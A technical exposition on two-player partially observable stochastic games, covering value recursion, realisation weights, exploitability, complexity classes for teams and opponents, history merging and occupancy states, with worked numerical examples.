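The chance factor matters in the problem of the two rescuers, where each receives a signal that is right with probability 0.8. Suppose both follow their signals. Both signals are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rescuers gain 10 points. Both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they lose 10. The signals disagree with probability 0.32, and the rescuers split up and lose 2. With no discounting, the value is 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36. The rescuers' own factors are all 0 or 1 because each follows a deterministic rule.

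### Working backwards over joint histories

Many trajectories begin the same way, and the direct sum recomputes the shared part for each one. A recursion avoids this by starting at the last stage and computing, once for each joint history, the expected discounted reward from that point on.

The joint history may not reveal the hidden state, so the recursion needs the probability b(s | θ_t) of each state given everything both players have done and seen. At the start this is b_0(s). After actions a and observations z, Bayes' rule gives

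b(s′ | θ_t, a, z) = Σ_s b(s | θ_t) P(s′, z | s, a) / Pr(z | θ_t, a),

where Pr(z | θ_t, a) is the sum of the numerator over all s′. As Delage and colleagues point out, this belief depends only on the model and not on the strategies. The players choose their actions from their histories without seeing the state, so once we know the joint history, the fact that they took those actions tells us nothing more about the state.

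Set V_H = 0, since no reward follows the last stage. For each earlier stage,

V_t(θ_t) = Σ_a β^1_t(a^1 | θ^1_t) β^2_t(a^2 | θ^2_t) [ r(θ_t, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | θ_t, a) V_{t+1}(θ_t, a, z) ],

where r(θ_t, a) = Σ_s b(s | θ_t) r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The number at the empty joint history is V_0(β).

Matching pennies has two joint histories at stage 1. After heads, player 1 expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, which is 0.5 for q = 0.5. After tails, player 1 expects 1 − 2q, which is 0. The immediate reward at stage 0 is zero, so the value is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.315, as before.

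For the rescuers, the recursion groups the same outcomes differently. If both signals point left, the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and entering it together is worth about 8.82. The value is the same if both signals point right. The signals agree with probability 0.68, and disagreement is worth −2, so the expected value is 0.68 × 8.82 − 0.32 × 2, which is again 5.36.

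The two methods always agree because they give the reward r(s_t, a_t) the same coefficient for each joint history, state and action. When we expand the recursion from the empty history, this coefficient is the product of γ^t, the players' action probabilities up to stage t, the probabilities of the observations so far, and the belief b(s_t | θ_t). The denominator in Bayes' rule at each stage is the probability of that stage's observations, so the two cancel. Together, the observation probabilities and the belief reduce to the chance factor up to stage t, summed over the earlier hidden states. The sum over trajectories gives the same coefficient when we group the trajectories that share this joint history, state and action, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.

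### Linear in one stage, but not in a whole strategy

Suppose everything is fixed except player i's decision rule at stage t. A trajectory passes through exactly one private history of player i at that stage, so its probability contains exactly one number from the rule. The value therefore has the form

Σ_{θ^i_t} Σ_a β^i_t(a | θ^i_t) g(θ^i_t, a),

where the numbers g do not depend on the rule. This is linear in the whole rule at once, not only in its distribution at a single history. Delage and colleagues prove the property by induction from the last stage backwards. It concerns one player's rule: if both players' rules for the same stage vary together, the value contains products of their probabilities.

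In matching pennies each player makes only one decision that matters, so the value is also linear in each player's whole strategy. For example, V_0 is a straight line in p for any fixed q. The value may not be linear in the strategy of a player who makes two decisions in a row, because a trajectory's probability then contains a product of two of that player's own probabilities. This is why the "A then B" player lost half the expected score when averaging two plans stage by stage.

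An algorithm that averages the probabilities of two optimal behavioural strategies can produce a poor one, as in an example by Delage and colleagues. A walker starts at 0 on a number line and takes two steps, each one unit up or down. The walker scores 1 for ending at +2 or −2 and 0 for ending back at 0. "Always up" and "always down" both score 1, so both are optimal. If the walker averages their probabilities at each history, each step is decided by a fair coin toss, and the expected score falls to 1/2.

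### Realisation weights

The value becomes linear again if we describe a strategy by its realisation weights, the products of a player's own action probabilities that served earlier to average strategies. The weight of a private history followed by an action includes the probability of that action:

ρ^i(θ^i_t, a^i_t) = ∏_{k=0}^{t} β^i_k(a^i_k | θ^i_k).

Each player's factor in the probability of a trajectory is the weight of that player's full sequence of actions in it. Each term in the formula for V_0 therefore contains exactly one weight from each player, so V_0 is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed.

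For the walker, let ρ(up, up) and ρ(down, down) be the weights of the two successful sequences. The value is simply their sum:

| Strategy | ρ(up, up) | ρ(down, down) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the probabilities | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average of the weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing the weight of a history and action by the weight of the history alone turns the weights back into a behavioural strategy, as in Kuhn's conversion. In the last row, the walker first goes up with probability 1/2 and, after going up, goes up again with probability (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. The walker therefore chooses the first step by a coin toss and then repeats it.

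A set of weights is valid if none of them is negative, the empty history has weight 1, and the weights of the actions available at each private history add up to the weight of that history. Since these conditions are linear, the average of two valid sets is also valid.

A realisation weight leaves out chance and the other player's choices, so it is not the probability that the history occurs. In the decentralised tiger problem, a player who listens with probability 1 at stage 0 gives weight 1 to both "listened, heard left" and "listened, heard right". The weights at one stage can therefore add up to more than 1.

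Several researchers arrived at this description independently. Von Stengel (1996) developed it for computation in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, under the name *sequence form*. Its size grows in proportion to the game tree, while the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. In Kuhn poker, Garrido-Merchán counts 13 weights for each player, including the fixed weight of the empty sequence, compared with 64 pure strategies. With these weights, a zero-sum game can be solved by linear programming.

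### The value of the game

In this notation, the minimax theorem says that

max_{β^1} min_{β^2} V_0(β^1, β^2) = min_{β^2} max_{β^1} V_0(β^1, β^2) = V_0\*,

where V_0\* is the value of the game. In matching pennies with γ = 0.9 it is 0.18, the undiscounted value of 1/5 times γ.

Von Neumann's theorem covers payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, so it does not apply directly to behavioural strategies in longer games, where the payoff may be nonlinear. A more general version would work if player 1's payoff were concave, meaning that the average of two strategies never had a lower payoff than the average of their payoffs. The walker's payoff is not concave, since averaging two strategies worth 1 each can give a strategy worth only 1/2.

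Delage and colleagues therefore prove the result through mixed strategies, whose payoffs are linear in the weights of the mixture. They use Kuhn's theorem to replace behavioural strategies with mixed ones without changing what either player can achieve, then von Neumann's theorem to swap the maximum and the minimum, and then Kuhn's theorem again to return to behavioural strategies. A proof using realisation weights is shorter, because the payoff is linear in them and averaging valid sets of weights gives another valid set.

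Both routes need perfect recall. Without it, a game may have no value in behavioural strategies, as in the guessing game where player 1 forgets their own first pick.

### Best responses

A best response to player 1's strategy is a strategy for player 2 that makes V_0 as small as possible. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 1's actions are random events with known probabilities, just like the draws from P. Those probabilities depend on player 1's private history, which player 2 can't see, so player 2 faces a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s_t, θ^1_t). Garrido-Merchán states the general rule that opponents with fixed strategies and hidden memories leave the remaining player with a POMDP. The rule fails if the opponents keep learning, because the probabilities then change while the player is trying to adapt to them.

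Player 2 can solve this POMDP backwards over their own private histories. At each one, player 2 works out how likely every pair (s_t, θ^1_t) is, given their own history and player 1's strategy, and then takes the action with the lowest expected total from there on:

W_t(θ^2_t) = min_{a^2} [ r(θ^2_t, a^2) + γ Σ_{z^2} Pr(z^2 | θ^2_t, a^2) W_{t+1}(θ^2_t, a^2, z^2) ].

Here r and Pr are averages over the pairs (s_t, θ^1_t) and over player 1's next action. Escudie and colleagues use a recursion of this kind in their conservative policy iteration method to compute what a fixed strategy guarantees. The minimum can run over single actions because a deterministic best response always exists.

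When p = 0.7 in matching pennies, player 2 knows that the hidden state is s_h with probability 0.7. If player 2 picks heads, player 1's expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.1. If player 2 picks tails, it is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. Player 2 therefore picks tails, and player 1's expected payoff after discounting is −0.36.

The minimum over player 2's choices has to come after averaging over everything that player 2 can't distinguish. Replacing player 2's average with a minimum in the recursion over joint histories gives the wrong answer, because player 2 would then pick tails after heads and heads after tails, and player 1 would get −0.9. Player 2 can't do this without seeing player 1's choice.

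### Exploitability

The profile with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 is worth 0.315 to player 1, which is more than the game's value of 0.18 because player 2 makes a mistake by playing q = 0.5. Playing p = 0.7 is still not a good strategy, since a best-responding opponent would push player 1 down to −0.36.

The payoff that a strategy secures against a best response is its *security level*, and exploitability is the distance between this level and the value of the game. For player 1's strategy β^1 it is

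V_0\* − min_{β^2} V_0(β^1, β^2),

and for player 2's strategy β^2 it is

max_{β^1} V_0(β^1, β^2) − V_0\*.

Neither player's exploitability can be negative, and a strategy with exploitability zero guarantees its player the value of the game. Under the definition by Escudie and colleagues, finding such a strategy solves the game for that player. In matching pennies, p = 0.7 has exploitability 0.18 − (−0.36) = 0.54. Player 1's best response to q = 0.5 is heads, which is worth 0.45, so q = 0.5 has exploitability 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27.

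For a profile, Delage and colleagues report the average of the two exploitabilities, here 0.405. In the average, the value of the game cancels:

½ [ max_{β′^1} V_0(β′^1, β^2) − min_{β′^2} V_0(β^1, β′^2) ].

Solving two POMDPs, one for each player's best response, is therefore enough, even when the value of the game is unknown. Here the calculation is (0.45 + 0.36)/2 = 0.405.

Kuhn poker is small enough that its value is known exactly, with the first player losing an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Garrido-Merchán recommends judging a trained player by how far it falls below this value against a best response, rather than by its winnings against its training partner. A weak partner can make a weak strategy look strong, as player 2 does above.

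Papers scale the measure differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Delage and colleagues divide the gap between the two security levels, which is twice the average exploitability, by H(r_max − r_min), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at one stage. Their experiments use no discounting. With γ = 1, the profile above has security levels of −0.4 and 0.5, a gap of 0.9. Rewards range from −1 to 2 over two stages, so the reported figure would be 0.9/6, or 15%. This makes the profile look better than it is, because only one of the two stages can give a nonzero reward. The gap is 30% of the range of total payoffs possible in this game.

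A best response can itself take a long time to compute. Delage and colleagues ran out of time when computing security levels for the competitive tiger problem with five stages and the recycling robot problem with six, so they reported the gap between their algorithm's upper and lower bounds instead.

### Cutting off an infinite game

Some games have no natural last stage. If γ is less than 1, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so we can cut the game off at some stage T and solve the finite game that remains. Every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and the discounts from stage T onwards add up to γ^T/(1 − γ). The total reward that the cut removes therefore lies between γ^T r_min/(1 − γ) and γ^T r_max/(1 − γ), an interval of width

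γ^T (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

This width also limits how much a player can lose by ignoring the later stages. Let V_T\* be the value of the shortened game, and suppose player 1 follows an optimal strategy for it and then acts arbitrarily. In the infinite game, player 1 gets at least V_T\* + γ^T r_min/(1 − γ). Player 2 can similarly hold player 1 to at most V_T\* + γ^T r_max/(1 − γ). So player 1's strategy falls short of the best possible guarantee by no more than the width. For every T, the most player 1 can guarantee and the least player 2 can hold player 1 to also differ by at most the width. Since the width shrinks to zero as T grows, these two amounts are equal, and the infinite game has a value.

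Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards range from −1 to 1, and a loss of 0.1 is acceptable. The condition is

0.9^T × 2/0.1 ≤ 0.1, or 0.9^T ≤ 0.005.

At T = 50 the width is about 0.103, which is slightly too large, and at T = 51 it is about 0.093. The shortened game therefore needs 51 stages, numbered 0 to 50.

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds relatively few stages, and 73 are enough. Raising γ to 0.99 adds many more, and the game then needs 757 stages even with the original tolerance of 0.1. With γ = 1 the method fails, because rewards in the distant future count as much as those at the start.

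Delage and colleagues use the same idea to limit how far ahead their search has to look when the horizon is infinite. Their limit is somewhat longer because part of the permitted error has to cover the approximations in their algorithm. They tested only finite games, the longest of which had six stages.

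## How fast the policy space grows with the horizon

A six-stage game can be hard to solve, even though it is much shorter than the 51 stages that a discount factor of 0.9 required. Each extra stage multiplies the number of private histories, so the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of pure strategies grows much faster.

### Private histories and free probabilities

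Suppose each player has a actions and z possible observations. Each stage then extends a private history in one of az ways, so a player has (az)^t private histories at stage t. Over a whole game with horizon H the total is

1 + az + (az)² + … + (az)^{H−1} = ((az)^H − 1)/(az − 1).

With two actions and two observations, a player has at most 4^t histories at stage t, or 256 at stage 4. Two such players have at most 256², or 65,536, joint histories at that stage. These are upper limits because the rules of a particular game may make some histories impossible.

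A decision rule assigns a distribution over the a actions to each history. The probabilities in a distribution sum to 1, so a − 1 of them are free, and the rule for stage t contains (a − 1)(az)^t free probabilities. In the decentralised tiger problem, which has three actions and two noises, the rule has 2 free probabilities at stage 0, 12 at stage 1 and 432 at stage 3.

### Pure strategies

Many of the choices in a pure strategy never matter, because a player who follows a plan can't arrive at a history that contradicts it. Once we drop those histories, only the observations can vary. There are z^t observation sequences at stage t, and over the whole game the player has

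1 + z + z² + … + z^{H−1} = (z^H − 1)/(z − 1)

decision points. With a actions at each, the number of pure strategies is

a^((z^H − 1)/(z − 1)).

With H = 2 and a = z = 2, the player chooses a first action and an action to follow each of the two observations, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. Keeping all five private histories would give 2^5 = 32. Two of the five always contain the first action the player did not choose, so each of the 8 strategies would appear four times.

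| Horizon H | Private histories at the last stage | Private histories in total | Pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 128 |
| 4 | 64 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 256 | 341 | 2,147,483,648 |

The last column grows so fast because a plan for H + 1 stages consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a complete plan for the remaining H stages. If there are N plans for H stages, there are a·N^z plans for H + 1 stages. With a = z = 2, each new stage squares the number of plans and then doubles it. A sixth stage would bring the count to about 9.2 × 10^18.

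The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The number of pure strategies grows doubly exponentially, because its exponent grows exponentially. Keeping the contradictory histories makes both numbers larger but does not change the type of growth. Garrido-Merchán includes them when counting strategies and gets a 103-digit number for H = 5.

Observations contribute more to this growth than actions do. In a four-stage game with a = z = 2, doubling the number of actions raises the count from 32,768 to about a billion, while doubling the number of observations raises it to about 4 × 10^25. The number of hidden states does not appear in the formula. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that the number of states affects a brute-force search only through the time it takes to evaluate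 each strategy profile.

With a single uninformative observation (z = 1), a player has only H decision points and a^H pure strategies. Even this can be too many for a method that handles pure strategies one by one. The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is to build a matrix with a row for each pure strategy of player 1 and a column for each pure strategy of player 2. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that, for a POSG, this matrix is in general doubly exponential in the size of the game. At H = 5 in the table above, it would have about 4.6 × 10^18 entries.

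The double oracle algorithm is designed to avoid building most of the matrix. It starts with one pure strategy per player and solves the game restricted to the strategies collected so far. It then adds each player's best response to that solution and repeats until neither player can gain by deviating. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough in practice, but they also construct games that take exponentially many.

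In one of these games, player 1 picks a string of k bits, one at a time, and player 2 wins only by guessing every bit. In equilibrium, all 2^k strings are equally likely. Player 1 can play this as a behavioural strategy by tossing a fair coin at each stage, but the equivalent mixture contains 2^k plans. The algorithm has to collect all of them to find the exact equilibrium, though it needs far fewer rounds for a good approximation.

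The next example also rules out approximation. Both players choose a k-bit number, again one bit at a time. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is a single pure strategy for each player, which is to choose the largest number. But if the largest number collected so far is M, the best response is never higher than M + 1. The algorithm therefore takes on the order of 2^k rounds from a random start, or about a million for k = 20.

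### Growth in a continuum of behavioural strategies

The dimension of the space of behavioural strategies grows exponentially with the horizon. This dimension is the number of free probabilities needed to specify one strategy. For a = z = 2, each history needs one free probability, so a strategy takes 1, 5, 21, 85 or 341 numbers for horizons 1 to 5. We use dimension instead of counting strategies because even a one-stage game has a continuum of them.

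With two actions, the decision rules for stage t form a cube with one axis for each private history, and the deterministic rules are its corners. At stage 3 there are 64 histories, so the cube has 2^64 corners, about 1.8 × 10^19. In general, with a actions and z observations, the number of deterministic rules is a^((az)^t), which grows doubly exponentially in t. This count includes actions at histories that the player's earlier rules could not have produced, because a decision rule must specify an action whatever the earlier rules were. After a given deterministic plan, only eight of the 64 histories are possible, which leaves 2^8 = 256 distinct ways to act.

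A program could also approximate the continuum with a grid. If it allows 11 levels for each probability (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), one player has 11^64 decision rules at stage 3, or about 4.5 × 10^66. At a fixed precision, the number of grid points grows doubly exponentially, like the number of corners.

Rounding to this grid moves each probability by at most 0.05. Over H stages, this can change the probability of any event by at most 0.05H, and so the value by at most 0.05H times the range of possible total payoffs. A longer game therefore needs a finer grid for the same accuracy. But a finer grid only replaces the 11 with a somewhat larger number, and most of the growth comes from the 64.

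This also explains why papers seem to disagree about the rate. Escudie and colleagues write that the space of decision rules grows exponentially with the horizon, which is true of its dimension. Oliehoek and colleagues write that the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially, which is true of deterministic joint policies. The dimension of occupancy states, which summarise a partial strategy profile, also grows exponentially.

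### Complexity for teams

A problem with a large strategy space is not necessarily hard, because an algorithm might solve it without examining most of that space. Complexity theory studies how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input, and that growth can be very different depending on what counts as the input.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NEXP is the corresponding class for exponential time, so the proposed solution may be exponentially long. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently.

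In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for a team of two or more players is NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some strategy profile reaches a target score, given the horizon and tables of transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. They require the horizon to be smaller than the number of hidden states. Without a limit like this, a horizon of only a few digits could make the game so long that writing down even one strategy would take more than exponential time.

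The easier half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP. With a limited horizon, a deterministic strategy is an exponentially long list of actions, and a computer can write down a proposed profile and calculate its value in exponential time.

For the other half, Bernstein and colleagues translate a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board of a given size can be tiled with given types of tile, under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The size is written in binary, so 100 digits can describe a board with about 2^100 squares along each side. In the team problem, each player receives the position of a randomly chosen square, one bit at a time, and then names a tile to put there. The team loses points if the players name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares.

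Neither player knows which square the other has received, so the only safe plan is for both to answer from the same valid tiling of the entire board, with one tile for each sequence of bits. The input remains small because the hidden state records only limited information about the two positions. The players have to remember the full positions, which their private histories already record.

Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the team problem has none either. If NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the team problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Oliehoek and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that finding a profile within a fixed absolute error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. Fast approximate methods for teams therefore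 can't guarantee such an error on every problem unless EXP equals NEXP.

The same question for one player is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A lone player's strategy can be as long as a team member's, but a program never has to store all of it. The best action at a history depends only on what can follow that history, so the program can examine one branch at a time and reuse its memory. In a team, the best action at one player's history depends on what the teammate does at every history the teammate might have at that point. The teammate's best actions depend in turn on what the first player does at other histories, so the program can't solve the branches separately.

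### Complexity for competing teams

In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one team can guarantee itself a positive expected reward whatever an opposing team does. The input is again the set of tables, and the game lasts as many steps as the tables have bits. When each team has at least two players, the problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP machine could solve if it could also get immediate answers to questions in NP.

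The machine first guesses strategies for one team, which takes exponential time. It then builds an exponentially large game with those strategies written into the rules, and uses its extra power to check whether the opponents have a reply that spoils the guarantee. To prove hardness, Goldsmith and Mundhenk extend the tiling puzzle to two boards. The first team has to tile one board so that no tiling of the second board can start from the first board's last row, and the second team tries to find such a tiling.

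They consider only deterministic strategies, which affects the answer. In the lopsided matching pennies game, for example, player 1 can secure a positive reward only by randomising, so under their criterion player 1 can't secure one.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open how hard the problem is with one player on each side. Their method places it in NEXP^NP, but their hardness proof relies on comparing teammates' answers. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen later proved completeness for the same class with two teams of any size, under one particular notion of rational competition.

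### Why two-player zero-sum games look easy

Algorithms for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, such as the one by Koller and Megiddo (1992), run in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. This is compatible with the growth of the strategy space, because the tree of a POSG is exponentially large in the horizon. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, treat separately the cases where the input is measured by the size of the tree and by the length of the rules. They point out that the length of the rules suits board games and video games better, because nobody writes out the tree of such a game in advance.

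A game with two hidden states and a = z = 2 has tables containing 64 transition probabilities and 8 rewards, whatever the horizon. Each stage has 4 possible pairs of actions, and each pair can lead to up to 8 combinations of a new state and two observations. The game tree has up to 8.4 million end points for five stages and up to 281 trillion for ten. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the tree therefore takes exponential time in the horizon.

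That is still much better than doubly exponential. The saving comes from linear programming over realisation weights. A player has only one weight for each combination of a history and an action, plus one for the empty history. With a = z = 2 and ten stages, this makes 699,051 weights, compared with about 9 × 10^307 pure strategies. But at 20 stages each player would have about 733 billion weights.

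A team can't use the same shortcut. In a zero-sum game, fixing one player's weights makes the other's problem linear, and duality turns the two opposed problems into a single linear program. A team's value also contains products of the two players' weights, but both players want to maximise it. A search over both sets of weights together can get stuck at a poor profile that neither teammate can improve alone, as when both choose 0 in Garrido-Merchán's coordination game.

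With the same tables and the same limit on the horizon, solving a two-player zero-sum game therefore takes at most exponential time. The team problem, with two partners who can't communicate, is NEXP-complete, which makes it harder unless EXP equals NEXP.

| Problem | Input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One player | Tables and a limited horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Team of two or more | Tables and a limited horizon | NEXP-complete |
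| Two teams of two or more, deterministic strategies | Tables, whose length sets the number of steps | NEXP^NP-complete |
| Two-player zero-sum game, perfect recall | Complete game tree | Polynomial time |

### Merging histories without loss

These results describe the worst case. In many games, a player doesn't need to distinguish all the histories. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan showed in 2009 how to merge some of them without lowering the best value a team can reach. In 2016, Dibangoye and colleagues used this idea to compress occupancy states.

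Suppose we know the decision rules that everyone used before stage t. Two private histories θ and θ̃ of player i are *probabilistically equivalent* if

Pr(s, θ^j_t | θ) = Pr(s, θ^j_t | θ̃)

for every hidden state s and every private history θ^j_t of the other player. In words, both histories lead player i to the same beliefs about the state and about what the other player has seen and done.

Oliehoek and colleagues illustrate this with the decentralised tiger problem. Suppose both players listen at the first two stages. Player 1 might hear "left, left", "left, right", "right, left" or "right, right". After "left, right", the two noises cancel out, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Player 2 has heard "left, left" with probability 0.3725, "right, right" with the same probability, and each mixed sequence with probability 0.1275. After "right, left", these probabilities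 are the same, and so is the probability of the tiger's position given both players' histories. The two histories are therefore equivalent, which reduces player 1's four histories to three.

If both players keep listening, only the number of "left" noises matters, not their order. After ten stages, each player has 2^10 = 1,024 possible observation sequences, which fall into only 11 equivalence classes. With three actions, there are 3^11 = 177,147 deterministic ways to act on the classes, whereas the number of ways to act on the separate sequences, 3^1,024, has 489 digits.

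Merging θ and θ̃ loses no value because any continuation has the same expected value after both histories, whatever the other player does from now on. If an optimal team profile treats them differently, we can copy the continuation from one to the other and the profile will still be optimal. The histories also remain equivalent as they grow, provided the player takes the same action and receives the same observation after both.

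A program can therefore merge histories at each stage without ever writing out all the original ones. It keeps the classes from the previous stage, extends each with the z possible observations, and checks the results for new equivalences. Oliehoek and colleagues contrast this with a 2005 method by Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues, which merges histories with similar estimated payoffs but gives no guarantee about the quality of the final strategy.

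### The role of the other player's past

Equivalence depends on the decision rules the other player has already used as well as on the rules of the game. Suppose player 2 listens at the first stage and always opens the left door at the second, while player 1 listens both times. Opening the door resets the tiger's position, and the noises that follow carry no information.

After either "left, right" or "right, left", player 1 again thinks that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. But the two histories are no longer equivalent, because player 1's first noise is still evidence about what player 2 first heard. The probability that player 2 first heard "left" is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 if player 1 first heard "left", but only 0.255 if player 1 first heard "right". Player 2 may use its first noise to decide what to do next, so player 1 may need to remember its own, even though the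 tiger has since moved.

Now "left, left" and "left, right" are equivalent, because the second noise was random. After the change in player 2's decision rule, one pair of histories can no longer be merged, but another pair can. A planner therefore has to merge histories separately for each partial strategy profile, rather than once before the search begins.

Merging equivalent histories causes no trouble for a team during play, because the teammates follow the agreed profile. In a zero-sum game, merging preserves the value of the remaining game after a given partial profile. If player 1 acts differently at two equivalent histories, player 1 can mix the two continuations in proportion to the histories' probabilities and get the same expected payoff against any later play by the opponent. However, if the opponent departed from the partial profile earlier, the histories may no longer be equivalent.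 A strategy that ignores the difference may then be unsafe, even if it was optimal against an opponent who followed the profile.

Some games allow no merging. In the tiling problem, each sequence of bits identifies a different square, and merging two sequences would force the player to put the same tile on both squares. The condition for merging is stricter than necessary when the other player's future strategy is known, because two histories may lead to different beliefs and still have the same best response. Oliehoek and colleagues use the stricter condition because it works for every future strategy the other player might choose.

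### Games that need little history

Some games are structured so that a player can forget most of the history. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies team problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, depending on how the players' actions and observations affect each other and on whether the team is trying to reach a goal.

One such case, which Garrido-Merchán lists as NP-complete, is a team in which each player fully observes a separate part of the state and can't influence the other's part. Only the reward connects them. Two robots that explore different areas and share credit for what they find would be an example. A robot that knows its current position doesn't need to remember how it got there, so its strategy can be a table with one action for each position and stage. The table is short enough to check in polynomial time.

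Free communication has a similar effect. If the players could share every observation as soon as they received it, they would have a common history. The team would then face a single-player problem, and the complexity class would drop from NEXP to PSPACE.

### Bounded memory

A designer can also limit what a player remembers, whether or not the forgotten information matters. Suppose a player has m memory states. A deterministic strategy then needs an action for each memory state and a rule for choosing the next memory state after each observation. Leaving aside the choice of the first memory state, this gives

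a^m · m^(mz)

strategies. With a = z = 2, there are 64 for two memory states and about a million for four. These numbers do not depend on the horizon, as long as the player uses the same rules at every stage.

The extreme case is a player who reacts only to the latest observation. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that finding such strategies for a team is NP-complete, as it is for a single player. The difference in complexity disappears because the strategies take up no more space than the tables of the game and a computer can evaluate them in polynomial time.

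Forgetting lowers the player's payoff whenever the forgotten information was useful. In the tiger problem, one noise locates the tiger with probability 0.85, and two matching noises raise this to 0.97. A player who remembers only the latest noise can't tell whether it matches the one before. If their fixed response to "left" is to listen, they will listen every time they hear "left", and if it is to open the right door, they will open it after a single noise.

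A small memory solves much of this problem. While both players listen, a player only needs to track how many more noises have come from one side than from the other. With five memory states, a player can count a lead of up to two in either direction and open a door when the lead reaches two, but cannot wait for a lead of three.

Against an opponent, forgetting hurts a player more if they forget their own actions, as in the guessing game. Forgetting also makes the calculation harder. Koller and Megiddo show that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even when the input is the complete game tree, and that the best behavioural strategy may need irrational probabilities.

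A variation on the absent-minded driver shows where irrational numbers come from. Suppose there are three identical exits, the second and third are worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the expected payoff is

p(1 − p) + p²(1 − p) = p − p³.

This is largest at p = 1/√3, or about 0.577. All the payoffs are whole numbers, but no fraction gives the exact optimum.

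*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) studies the connection between such polynomials and forgetful players. It shows that even when players forget only things connected with their own past actions, solving a game is still at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem not known to be in NP. The paper also gives restrictions, suggested by the bidding in bridge, under which such games can be solved in polynomial time.

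## Occupancy states: summarising a partial strategy profile

Discarding information can also help the planner, the program that chooses decision rules for both players before the game. If it works forwards from the first stage, its partial profile β_{0:t−1} gets longer with every stage. An occupancy state replaces this list of rules with the probability distribution over joint histories that the rules produce. This distribution is enough to evaluate every possible continuation.

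### What the planner needs at stage t

Delage and colleagues list three things that a description of the situation at stage t has to make possible:

1. Given the decision rules for stage t, the planner can calculate the expected reward at that stage and the description of the situation at stage t + 1.
2. The planner can solve the problem from stage t onwards by using solutions to the problems from stage t + 1 onwards.
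3. The planner can turn these solutions into strategies for the players.

Turning solutions into strategies is harder against an opponent than in a team. If player 1 picks heads with probability 2/5 in the lopsided matching pennies game, player 1 expects 1/5 whatever player 2 does at stage 1, so "always heads" is an optimal rule for player 2 for the rest of the game. But it is a poor choice as part of a whole strategy, because player 1 could switch to heads and win 2 every time.

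A player's private history does not fully describe the situation, because it leaves out how the opponent behaves. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. If the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability x, the probability that the opponent holds the jack is x/(1 + x). This ranges from 0 to 1/2 depending on x, while the second player's private history stays the same.

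A joint history contains everything that both players have done and seen, but a planner can't choose actions separately for each joint history, because each player sees only part of it. Take the two rescuers, whose signals are each correct with probability 0.8. If both signals point right, both rescuers should go right. If the first rescuer's signal points left and the second's points right, the two doors are equally likely to be correct, and a planner might send both rescuers left. The second rescuer would then have to go right in one case and left in the other, despite receiving the same signal in both. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, a planner that solved each joint history separately would predict 6 points for the team, which can get at most 5.36. The planner has to choose one rule for each rescuer that covers all the signals the other might have received.

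Together with the rules of the game, the partial strategy profile contains enough information to determine the probability of every joint history at stage t, and so the expected reward of any decision rules that follow. But it is unwieldy, and it distinguishes two situations whenever any earlier rule differs, even if the difference no longer matters. Oliehoek (2013) points out in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* that a team planner who used it to work backwards would need the best last decision for every possible partial profile. This would save at most one stage compared with trying every complete profile.

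### The distribution over joint histories

The occupancy state σ_t gives the probability of each joint history under the partial profile:

σ_t(θ_t) = Pr(θ_t | b_0, β_{0:t−1}).

Like the probability of a trajectory, it splits into a chance factor and one realisation weight for each player:

σ_t(θ_t) = C(θ_t) · ρ^1(θ^1_t) · ρ^2(θ^2_t).

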